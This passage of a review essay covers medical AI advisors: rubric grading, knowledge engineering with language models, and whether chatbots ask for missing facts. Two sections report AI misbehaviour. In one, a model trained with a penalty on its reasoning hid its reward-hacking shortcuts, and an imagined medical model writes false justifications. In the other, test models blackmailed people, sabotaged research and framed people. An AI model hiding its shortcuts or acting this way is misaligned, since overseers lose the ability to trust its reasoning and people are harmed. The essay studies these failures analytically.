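Two judges of MYCIN's meningitis advice had agreed only 59.1 per cent of the time. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but it is easier to agree on whether a reply orders a particular scan than on whether a whole treatment is acceptable. The experts in the cancer study were also applying existing criteria. Their agreement shows that those criteria were fairly clear, but not that another group of specialists would have chosen the same ones, and the meningitis judges had differed over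 which criteria to use.

### What a rubric leaves ungraded

Most rubrics grade the answer, not the reasoning. The reply about chest pain scores 72 per cent whether the model recognised a possible heart attack or recommends an ambulance to everyone who mentions their chest. *FaithMed* is an exception because its criteria apply to the reasoning steps.

The cancer rubrics grade part of the reasoning by checking whether a reply uses the key findings in the record. This isn't enough, because a model can find the right facts and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. GPT-5.1 often did this in staging, where it scored 90.0 out of 100 for its use of evidence and 54.2 for the quality of its decisions.

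Developers can also use a rubric as a training reward, with the judging model's score in place of an answer key. This extends reinforcement learning to open-ended advice, but the model being trained learns whatever earns points. For example, a rubric that mostly rewards coverage encourages replies that mention everything.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed only the prompt. A detailed, checklist-like request raised average decision quality in 28 of the 30 models. It also lowered faithfulness to the patient's record in 28 of the 30, as replies added claims the record did not support. Training could strengthen that tendency, since it would reward the extra items many thousands of times. Subtracting points for unsupported claims would help, provided the judging model can check the claims against the record.

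A model can also score much higher when it has access to the content a rubric expects, as GPT-5.2 did with retrieval in the VerClin study on HealthBench Professional (Hicks et al., 2026). A developer who trains on a rubric therefore needs to test the model against criteria from physicians who did not help write that rubric.

### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Penalising faults in a model's private reasoning could catch errors that rubrics for answers miss, but it can backfire. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google learned this when it accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning in one training run. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

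The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent at the end. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. If those features reliably indicate the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

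Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grader. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty stopped the model from mentioning them in the original run. The original run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact rates may not carry over to other training. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

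A medical model could learn the same habit. Suppose it learns that the longest option in an exam question is usually correct, and writes this in its reasoning. A step scorer will mark that line down because it isn't medical reasoning. The model can raise its score by changing how it picks answers, or by still picking the longest option and writing a plausible medical argument for it. The second is often easier. A physician reading the reasoning would then be less likely to notice the problem than before the training.

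The danger depends on how developers use the scores. Choosing among finished chains, as in the votes on MedQA, does not change the model. But Yun and colleagues also trained a model on its highest-scoring chains, and GUIDER rewards the written path directly. Rewarding sound medical steps differs from penalising an admission, so the effect may be weaker. The main results of both studies measure answers and written reasoning, not whether the reasoning determined the answers. Developers could check this by running Chen and colleagues' planted-hint test before and after training.

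### Training on reasons

The evidence is better for showing a model good explanations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure in Anthropic's older Claude models. In tests using fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed people for crimes to achieve a goal. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 per cent of trials.

The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then generated new replies using extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its ethical obligations, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved just as well in these replies but explained why more often. Training on these replies cut the rate to about 3 per cent.

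An even less direct method worked at least as well. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model did as well on the tests as it did with 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the tests, and it did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 per cent, rather than about 1 per cent.

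These results fit what Clancey learned from the tetracycline rule, that a reason can guide a decision in cases the rule's author never considered. But they do not isolate the effect of the reasons, because the rewriting also changed the replies in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues say that they do not fully understand why several of their methods work, and they do not claim that the methods would stop a model from learning shortcuts that its training rewarded. The tests covered a few kinds of misconduct in models that Anthropic has since replaced.

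"Reasoning" here means the explanation the assistant gave the user. The researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning in these examples, so this evidence does not conflict with Google's. A developer could train a medical advisor on well-explained advice and leave its private reasoning ungraded, which would keep that reasoning more useful for spotting shortcuts.

It is unclear whether this would improve medical judgement, since prescribing differs from resolving an ethical dilemma. A developer could test it by training one copy of a model on a set of prescribing rules and another on the same rules with their reasons, such as that an antibiotic binds calcium. Both copies would then be asked about invented antibiotics, some of which bind calcium, to see whether the second copy had learned anything more from the reasons.

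## Can language models take over the knowledge engineer's work?

Guideline text, executable rules and rubrics all depend on people writing down what specialists know, which is still slow. Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, attribute this to repeated exchanges between developers and clinicians, whose main job is patient care. They prompted eight language models to write a set of triage rules instead.

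Knowledge engineers called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. A language model could ease it by writing rules from what it learned in training, by learning rules from cases, or by interviewing experts.

### Rules from the model's own knowledge

Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, built a program that questions a model and stores the answers in Prolog. This programming language works backwards from a question to the facts that could answer it, much as MYCIN did. The process has four steps:

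1. The user names a topic, such as Plato, and sets how many related concepts to request each time and how many further rounds to run.
2. The model returns the concepts, the relations between them, and a short explanation of each relation.
3. The program writes each relation as a fact, such as `written_by(hamlet, william_shakespeare)`, and keeps the explanation beside it as a comment.
4. The program then asks the same question about each new concept until it has finished the last round.

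With ten concepts per query and two rounds after the first, the program sends 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 queries. The researchers estimate that this takes eight minutes, costs $1.20 and yields about 3,000 facts. PUFF's 55 rules took up to 50 hours of a physiologist's time. But those rules combined several measurements into a judgement, while most of the program's facts only link two things.

The researchers checked ten random lines on each of 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy against reference works. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 248 of the 250 right and GPT-4.1 got 249. An automatic comparison of 76 facts with the public database Wikidata confirmed only 36 at first, mostly because the program had looked up the wrong entry, such as the 1948 film for "Hamlet". After the researchers corrected these mismatches and left out 14 facts that the comparison could not settle, 60 of the remaining 62 were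 right. Wikidata confirmed none of the nine claims about who had influenced whom, which need more judgement than a date of birth.

These checks show that the stored facts were mostly true, but not whether important ones were missing. The bottleneck has also moved from writing facts to checking them. The researchers estimate that a larger run would produce 25,000 facts for about $10.50. At 99.2 per cent accuracy, about 200 of them would be wrong, and an expert who spent ten seconds on each fact would need 69 hours to check them all.

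The model supplies this knowledge, and an expert only corrects the file. That can work for facts that many books repeat. But none of PUFF's rules appeared in a medical textbook when the physiologist supplied them, and a model is unlikely to produce a rule that nobody has published. A plausible rule base is also not evidence of expertise, since people who knew nothing about a subject produced plausible ones in the Nottingham experiments. Prolog makes the model's answers readable, but a doctor who doubts one still has no named expert or guideline to consult.

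A model can instead work from a named document. *The Agentic Leash* (2026) describes a system that turns a text into a causal map, a diagram of which factors increase or reduce which others, and quotes the text to support each link. The quotes make the links easier to check, but the system extracted 12, 15, 20 or 24 factors from one newspaper article, depending on the prompt and the model.

### Rules learned from patients' records

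The system in *Medical Heuristic Learning* combines a language model's knowledge with data. A statistical program summarises each variable in the patients' records and measures how closely it is associated with the outcome. Separately, the model receives the task description and the names of the variables, without the data. For each variable, it writes the expected relationship with the outcome, a medical reason, a suggested threshold and a level of confidence.

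The model then uses both sets of evidence to write a short Python program that classifies patients by a branching tree or a points score. The system runs the program on the training patients and shows the model a sample of the errors, including patients the previous version classified correctly. The model then makes a small change to a threshold, weight or condition. The system stores every working version with a written reason for the change, and selects the one that does best on a separate set of patients. The selected program runs without the language model.

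In one run on critical care data, the first version identified about 95 per cent of the positive cases but only 15 per cent of the negative ones. The system selected version 9, which was better balanced. An engineer can read each change between versions.

The method did best when data were scarce. With ten training patients, it scored an F1 of 0.623 at predicting depression from blood measurements and 0.685 on the critical care task. CORELS, an established method for learning lists of rules, scored 0.411 and 0.520. With more patients, several conventional methods performed better. On the critical care data, it was the only method that correctly identified more than 40 per cent of both positive and negative cases when one group outnumbered the other 50 to 1 in training.

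These F1 scores overstate how well the rules perform, because half the test patients were positive and a program that labelled everyone positive would score 0.667. In a comparison of seven versions of the system built on different models, the best F1 for depression was 0.664. The rules with that score found 90 per cent of the people with depression but also flagged 81 per cent of those without it, so they classified about 55 per cent of patients correctly. This may be because blood measurements carry little information about depression, but a clinician still could not use rules this inaccurate, however readable they are.

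The researchers also simulated a hospital that stops recording one set of sepsis criteria and adopts another. With only 40 patients under the new criteria, revising the old rules gave an F1 of 0.685, compared with 0.665 for starting from scratch. Accuracy was about 59 per cent either way, because the revised rules caught more positive cases but raised more false alarms.

The automatic checks test such things as whether the code loads and has the right name. They do not establish that the medical reasons are correct, so a clinician still has to read them. The system also reports which cases a change has broken but may keep the change anyway, whereas ripple-down rules protect the conclusions for stored cases.

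### Learning from what experts do

Records can also show how experts behave. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 320 conversations in which a child makes a mistake in mathematics and both a novice tutor and an expert teacher respond. They asked the model to set out the experts' thinking as a series of steps, and compared the result with a three-step procedure that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with four expert tutors.

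GPT-4o then replied to new mistakes using each set of steps. On a scale from 0 to 10, replies based on the conversations scored 0.25 points higher than replies based on the interviews. Steps that GPT-4o had written without seeing any conversations did about as well as the interview steps. Among people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, those who received the steps from the conversations scored 0.52 points higher, relative to the experts, than those who received the interview steps. Most of this gain was in how caring the replies were, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant.

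This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. GPT-4o both wrote the steps and scored the replies, and it rated its own best replies above the experts'. The scores therefore measure how well the replies met the criteria, not whether the steps describe how the experts decided. The steps it wrote from the conversations included acknowledging the student's effort and ending with encouragement, which would raise a score for caring. But GPT-4o also included steps about the student's feelings when it had seen no conversations, so it may not have learned these from the experts.

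A hospital could check whether the model's account predicts the decisions of the hospital's specialists better than a textbook does. Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests the same test for experts' own explanations.

### Interviewing the expert

Language models can conduct a competent interview. *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) tested a chatbot that asks people what they need from new software. In 33 simulated interviews, it made about as many errors as human interviewers. In *SparkMe* (2026), a model interviewed experts from seven professions for up to 45 minutes each, but the questions were about how the experts used AI tools, not how they made professional judgements.

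Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested whether a model-led interview captures how people decide. A model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and they then answered 25 questions about moral and social dilemmas. A second model predicted their answers from the transcripts. It scored 0.400, while guessing the other participants' most common answer scored 0.407. Follow-up questions tailored to each person did no better than four fixed ones.

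A third model examined the errors on the 17 multiple-choice questions. For 85 per cent of the errors, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the other options. Yet the same transcripts helped to predict people's personality types. The interviewer had asked about people's lives and character, not about decisions like the ones they would face.

The participants were not specialists, and their dilemmas had no correct answers, so the figures do not apply to medicine. But the result supports the knowledge engineers' practice of asking about particular cases. A physician interviewed by a model about her general approach to chest pain may give thoughtful answers that would not help predict which patients she would send to hospital.

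An automated interviewer also needs a criterion for when to stop. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) describes an agent that questions employees until it has acquired all the relevant knowledge. In practice, nobody has a complete list of that knowledge to check the answers against. Even the human-led sessions at Nottingham brought out only part of what each geology student knew.

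### Asking for verdicts instead of explanations

In *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025) divide the work differently. The model suggests factors that might matter and groups them under broader questions. The expert corrects the list and then judges hypothetical cases. They put the resulting decision rule into a language model's prompt, a method they call causal prompt engineering.

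In the worked example, a research team is deciding whether to apply for a grant. Seven yes-or-no factors, such as whether the project fits the call and whether the team has partners, give 128 combinations. To avoid asking the expert about all of them, the method assumes that improving a factor never makes the decision worse. If the expert rejects a project that fits the call badly but is strong on the other six factors, the method can reject all 64 combinations with a bad fit. In the example, four verdicts from the expert settle 83 of the 128.

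This saves the expert a great deal of time, but it also spreads mistakes. An expert who would make an exception for one of the 64 combinations never gets the chance to mention it. The assumption also needs care in medicine. Potassium, for example, can be dangerously low or high, so the factor "potassium is normal" would satisfy the assumption but "potassium is high" would not. An engineer can guard against both problems by asking the expert about a few of the cases the method inferred.

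### Are plain text files enough?

Some researchers think capable models make formal rules unnecessary. Allen and colleagues raised the possibility in 2023 that specialists could write their knowledge in ordinary language, without an engineer to translate it, but warned that this assumes the model will draw predictable conclusions. *BC Protocol* (2026) argues that training a model requires experts' reasoning in natural language rather than formal rules. *Improving Clinical Decision-Making in Treating Airway Diseases With an Expert System* uses the term "expert system" for an advisor built on NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about uploaded documents.

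In *Deep reflective reasoning in interdependence constrained structured data extraction from clinical notes*, Huang, Nezafati and colleagues (2026) did knowledge engineering, even though the result was still text. They rewrote a guide to lung cancer staging as numbered rules, which the model could find and cite more easily, and made the search return whole sections so that conditions would not get lost. They write that developers can simply gather the knowledge as "text files in a designated directory", but they did more than that themselves.

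One system extracts facts about tumours from medical reports, then repeatedly checks its answers against one another, the report and the text files. For lung cancer, this checking raised the accuracy of the tumour stage from 68.0 to 83.3 per cent. In 24 of 217 colorectal cases, however, one or two items kept switching between two values and never settled. Under the staging guide, the stage depends on three findings: the tumour itself, the lymph nodes and distant spread. Once those are known, a few lines of code could look up the stage and give the same result every time.

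The model in both tests was Llama 3.3, and current models would probably do better. GPT-4, an older model, followed a COVID-19 guideline almost perfectly when the prompt set it out as if-then steps. Plain text may therefore be enough to get the right advice when the guideline is short and clear.

Guidelines kept as text are harder to check and reuse than formal rules. Software can search the rules for conflicts and gaps, as ONCOCIN's checker did. The rules also give the same result after a hospital replaces its language model, whereas a hospital that relies on text files has to rerun its test cases. A reasonable compromise is to keep the guideline as text and encode only the thresholds, exclusions and lookup tables, where a small mistake can change the treatment.

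### Choosing experts and settling disagreements

Someone still has to decide whose knowledge to encode. *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (2026) describes an agent that makes charts from simulation data and was built on interviews with two experts. It states that one to three experts are enough for a coherent knowledge base. But a single expert's rules can be coherent even if most colleagues would reject them, and the experts who judged MYCIN's meningitis advice often disagreed with one another.

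*Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025) extends the term "expert" to AI systems and uses language models as a source of causal knowledge. If specialists disagree, a model's answer may reflect the view most common in its training text, and the reader cannot tell that there was any disagreement.

Kovalerchuk and Fegley show why a simple vote is also a poor solution. In their example, three experts consider a grant application that fits the call and is innovative but lacks resources. Two accept it and one rejects it, so a vote would accept it. If the team asks the dissenting expert for her reasons, they may find that she knows the situation better. They may also find that the description left out a fact, and that adding a fourth question brings all three to agree. A model could record the discussion and draft the new question, but the experts would have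 to agree that it settles the matter.

### Is reviewing a draft a weaker safeguard?

Experts have to recall what matters when they write a rule, but they can approve a fluent draft without doing so. They can also overlook a missing rule, because there is no text to object to. The physician who reviewed Cancer Copilot spent only a few seconds on each answer about the breast cancer patients, although these were facts about patients rather than rules.

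Spot checks may not reveal the problem either. Suppose a specialist would order an urgent scan in 2 of 128 possible combinations of findings, and the draft rules never order one. The rules agree with the specialist on 98 per cent of the combinations but miss every patient who needs the scan. Kovalerchuk and Fegley's mathematical analysis also shows a low overall error rate despite the loss of almost all the positive cases.

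Experts also leave things out when they write rules themselves, so a draft may remind them of something they would have forgotten. An engineer can get this benefit and keep the experts' judgement independent by having them decide a set of cases before they see the draft. Kovalerchuk and Fegley's method works like this when the expert gives the verdicts. An optional version loses that independence because the model proposes how to combine the factors and the expert only approves or rejects the proposal.

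A developer can measure how well a review works by planting errors in the draft. If a specialist finds 15 of 20 planted errors, the review catches about 75 per cent. If she also finds six genuine errors, the draft probably contained about eight, leaving about two undetected. This assumes that genuine errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. The developer can also test whether she notices omissions by deleting several rules that other specialists consider essential.

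## Does the advisor ask for the facts its advice depends on?

A program with correct rules still gives bad advice if it lacks the fact that decides the case. MYCIN used backward chaining to work out which facts it needed and asked the physician for them, but the physician could not volunteer anything else. A chatbot lets the user type anything, in any order, but may answer without the fact that matters most.

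### One headache, two dialogues

Suppose a woman writes that she has had a terrible headache since lunch and asks what to take. A simplified triage rule, invented for this example, sends her to hospital at once if any of these is true:

- the pain reached its worst within five minutes
- she has a fever and a stiff neck
- she is confused, or part of her body is weak or numb
- she has recently hit her head and takes a blood thinner.

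The first condition is included because a sudden, severe headache can be a sign of bleeding around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage). The advisor can't tell from her message whether any of the four conditions is met.

A program built like MYCIN would start by asking how quickly the pain came on. If it had peaked within a minute, the program could stop and send her to hospital. Otherwise it would ask about fever and then go through the remaining questions. If she couldn't remember, MYCIN's engine would ignore the condition about timing, so the program's author would need to write another rule for patients who cannot say.

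She could not volunteer that her sister had a brain haemorrhage at the same age. The MYCIN team did try to let physicians volunteer facts. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that the facts their program extracted from a written case description were largely correct, but that it missed many. The team also pointed out that volunteering was logically unnecessary, because MYCIN eventually asked about everything it considered relevant. But MYCIN could consider a fact relevant only if it appeared in one of its rules.

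A chat model can easily understand the remark about the sister. But it might recommend paracetamol and a dark room without asking about the timing of the headache, and the woman would not know that anything was missing. It would be better if the model also told her to go to hospital if the pain came on suddenly, as it might, but she would still have to decide for herself whether a headache that built up while she washed the dishes was sudden.

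*What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of health conversations with chatbots, notes that people generally leave needed details out of their first message, partly because they don't know which ones matter. In one example, a user asks how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentions that a clinician had called it genetic.

### What happened when the public used the models

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study at Oxford with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted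 website.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

After their conversations, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

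On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often in conversation than when they had the whole scenario. Participants then named a relevant condition in their conclusions at least 34 points less often than the models had mentioned one. Better questions could reduce the first gap but would do little about the second. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants were poor at picking out the correct ones.

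Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants added symptoms later in only seven of those 16, sometimes because the model asked. But missing facts do not explain every failure. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

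The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether people using them would do any better. The participants were also not ill. Unlike real patients, they had the symptoms written out for them, but they had less reason to answer carefully.

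The researchers then repeated the study with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than people did. Their scores on each scenario only weakly predicted people's choice of action and did not predict the conditions people named. Most tests of how well models ask questions rely on simulated patients.

### Ordering tests on real hospital cases

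Doctors also gather facts by examining patients and ordering tests. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, tested language models on this task using the records of 2,400 patients who came to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain. Each patient had one of four conditions, such as appendicitis or pancreatitis. The model received the patient's history and had to request examinations, laboratory tests and scans before it gave a diagnosis.

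The three models that could attempt this task were Llama 2 and two of its derivatives, all now obsolete. When they had to request information instead of receiving it all at once, their accuracy fell from 58.8 to 45.5 per cent, from 67.8 to 54.9 per cent and from 65.1 to 53.9 per cent. One of them, WizardLM, requested a physical examination in only 63.9 per cent of cases, although every relevant guideline calls for one.

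The paper also compares the models with four hospital doctors on 80 of the patients, with all the information provided at the start. The models' average accuracy was 16 to 25 points below the doctors', so the models were worse at interpreting a complete case. The doctors did not have to choose tests, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would have been better at that.

These models typically did best when given the history and the result of a single type of examination, and worse when given all the facts. A developer who improves an advisor's questions therefore also has to check that the advisor can use the answers.

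### Benchmarks that hide the facts

*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini et al., 2026) makes a similar comparison with newer models. It turns 1,000 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. In each of up to 50 turns, it can question a simulated patient, who answers only what the model asks, or request a test. It receives a test result only if the patient's real doctors had done that test.

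The table gives the percentage of diagnoses that were correct or partly correct. For the last column, the researchers removed the diagnoses from GLM 5.3 Flash's consultations and had the other models make their own.

| Model | Whole case at the start | Had to ask | Given GLM's consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7 | 54.4 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1 | 50.3 | 54.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
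| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7 | 38.5 | 52.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 25.7 | 44.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9 | 23.6 | 48.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1 | 21.9 | 45.9 |

GPT-6 Luna was the best of the seven when given the whole case but came third when it had to ask for the facts. With GLM's questions and answers, it did about as well as GLM, so its weakness was mainly in collecting the facts. Llama 4 Scout's score doubled with the same material. Some of these gains may have come from GLM's written readings of X-rays and other images, which were also in the consultations.

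Asking more questions did not ensure a correct diagnosis. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 both used nearly all their 50 turns, yet GPT-6 Luna was right almost twice as often. For most models, consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were slightly longer than those that ended in a right one. *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models know many medical associations but have trouble choosing the most useful next question. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, MediQ, in which simply prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse.

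The losses of 25 to 37 points in *Hx2Dx* probably overstate the problem for ordinary patients. The journal's cases tend to be unusual, and the full version of a case can include a result that almost gives away the diagnosis. Most of the models were small or built for speed. Ravenda and colleagues did not give physicians the same task, so it is unclear how many points a good doctor would have lost.

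*MentalHospital* (2026), a simulation of psychiatric interviews, does compare models with people. On its objective measures of clinical competence, 14 medical trainees scored 27 points higher on average than Baichuan-M2, the strongest of the specialised medical models, and eight experts scored 37 points higher. The experts also received higher ratings for interviewing (4.25 against 3.72 for the best model) because they gathered information more efficiently. The best models received higher ratings for expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22). A patient may therefore find a chatbot's interview kinder and not notice that it has missed something.

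Newer benchmarks score the interview as well as the diagnosis, because a wrong diagnosis alone doesn't show which questions the model failed to ask. *KlinikeBench* (2026) has 333 cases written by clinicians, each with a hidden scoring key. In *DiagTrace*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared models' questions with the course of published cases and found trade-offs between covering the evidence, following the order in the original report, and keeping the conversation short. The original order is a debatable standard, since another doctor might have reached the same diagnosis by a different route.

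Google's AMIE also took patients' histories itself, by text chat, in the trial with actors. Its plans compared well with the physicians', which suggests it asked for the important facts, because a plan is unlikely to suit a patient if the advisor has missed one. But this is only indirect evidence about its questions, since the main ratings were of the plans.

### Tests of consumer health assistants

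OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health assistant for the public, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52 per cent), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone straight to hospital.

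All 64 responses came from four cases covering just two conditions, worsening asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies, such as stroke, the assistant made no such error. The 52 per cent error rate is therefore good evidence of a serious weakness with asthma but a poor estimate of the rate for emergencies in general.

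The test could not show whether ChatGPT Health would have asked for a missing fact, because the prompt told it to choose one of four options without asking questions. When the description of a 24-year-old with a sore throat included a negative strep test, which checks for a bacterial infection, ChatGPT Health advised him to stay at home in all 16 responses. Without the test results, it advised him to see a doctor within 48 hours in 13 of 16. The researchers counted this as too cautious, but the assistant had no way to ask for the missing results, even though its advice depended on them.

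*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same 60 cases. On the four emergency cases, the models recommended too little urgency in 17 per cent of responses to the original prompt, and in 50 per cent when the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary messages and let the models answer freely. But all the errors in the free answers were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, and 60 per cent of the free answers told the patient to go to hospital if some further fact was true, such as having a particular symptom. The scoring counted only the main recommendation.

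Such an answer identifies the missing fact but leaves the patient to find it and act on it. That may be enough for someone with asthma who can tell that she is unable to finish a sentence. The Oxford results are a reason to doubt it, since participants often failed to use correct information already in the conversation.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports results for newer models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. These rates are much lower than 52 per cent, but they come from different cases.

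Models that are free to ask questions often don't. In Sayres, Hao and colleagues' *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 Americans discussed their own health questions with two chatbots. One of them, Google's unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked no questions in 90 per cent of its first replies. Developers now treat this as something to improve. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* counts recognising when more context is needed as progress, and HealthBench's criteria give credit for seeking it. However, HealthBench grades a single reply, so a model can earn that credit with a question that a real user would ignore.

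### Letting the missing facts choose the question

Cancer Copilot and VerClin already mark a fact as unknown when the record does not settle it. An advisor for patients could use those unknowns to decide what to ask:

1. The language model reads the patient's message and marks each fact in the rules as yes, no or unknown.
2. Ordinary code drops any fact that can no longer change the advice.
3. The code picks one of the remaining facts, and the model asks about it in plain language.
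4. The model records the answer, and the process repeats until the advice is settled.

The headache rule depends on six facts. If the woman mentions that her temperature is normal, the code doesn't need to ask about a stiff neck, because that condition requires both a fever and a stiff neck. If she then says she has not hit her head, blood thinners no longer matter. She has to answer at most three questions, about timing, confusion or weakness, and a blow to the head.

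This approach keeps MYCIN's guarantee that the program will seek any fact that decides its advice, and it lets the patient speak first. But it depends on the first step being right. If the model marks everything the patient did not mention as "no", the code will ask nothing and tell her to stay at home. The developer can reduce this risk as VerClin does, by leaving a fact unknown unless the patient's own words settle it.

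Patients can't find out some facts on their own, such as the kidney function of the woman with the bladder infection. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* therefore lets models pass a case on, as well as answer or ask. Here, the model could send her to a pharmacist who can look up the result.

The list also contains only what the people who wrote it thought relevant. The designers of Forsythe's migraine system worked from neurologists' ideas of what patients should know, and a list of triage questions could be just as one-sided. An advisor should therefore also ask whether anything else is worrying the patient, and a language model can use the answer in ways MYCIN could not.

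Developers can instead train a model to choose its own questions. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) describes two such methods, Sequential Diagnosis and Doctor-R1, which learn to adapt their questions or to consider the cost of asking. Training is more practical for rare diseases across all of medicine, where nobody has written a complete set of rules. For a common complaint with a few dangerous causes, a short list of questions is easier to check. The models in *Hx2Dx* all chose their own questions, so its results do not show how much a list would help.

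### Will people answer?

Every question takes time, and a patient at home can close the window. MYCIN's list of 50 or 60 questions grew as the team added rules. If 3 per cent of users leave at each question, 86 per cent remain after five questions and 22 per cent after fifty.

Sayres and colleagues found that people will answer questions if they notice them. Their second chatbot, trained to ask for context, asked specific questions in 88 per cent of its first replies. Conversations about symptoms averaged 4.96 turns with this chatbot and 3.29 with ordinary Gemini. Participants rated the second chatbot more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use next time. The study measured satisfaction and did not test whether the advice was more accurate.

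An earlier version placed its questions in the middle or at the end of long answers, and only one of ten participants replied to them directly. One participant thought they were "rhetorical questions to consider". In another small study, eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for four turns before it answered. These participants had agreed to an hour-long session, so they were probably more patient than someone seeking help for a headache.

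In the final version, the researchers put the questions in the main column and the best answer so far beside them. A patient who leaves early still gets some advice, but in an emergency a provisional answer could be falsely reassuring. The advisor should therefore ask first about the facts that would send someone to hospital, and clearly list any that are still missing next to the provisional answer.
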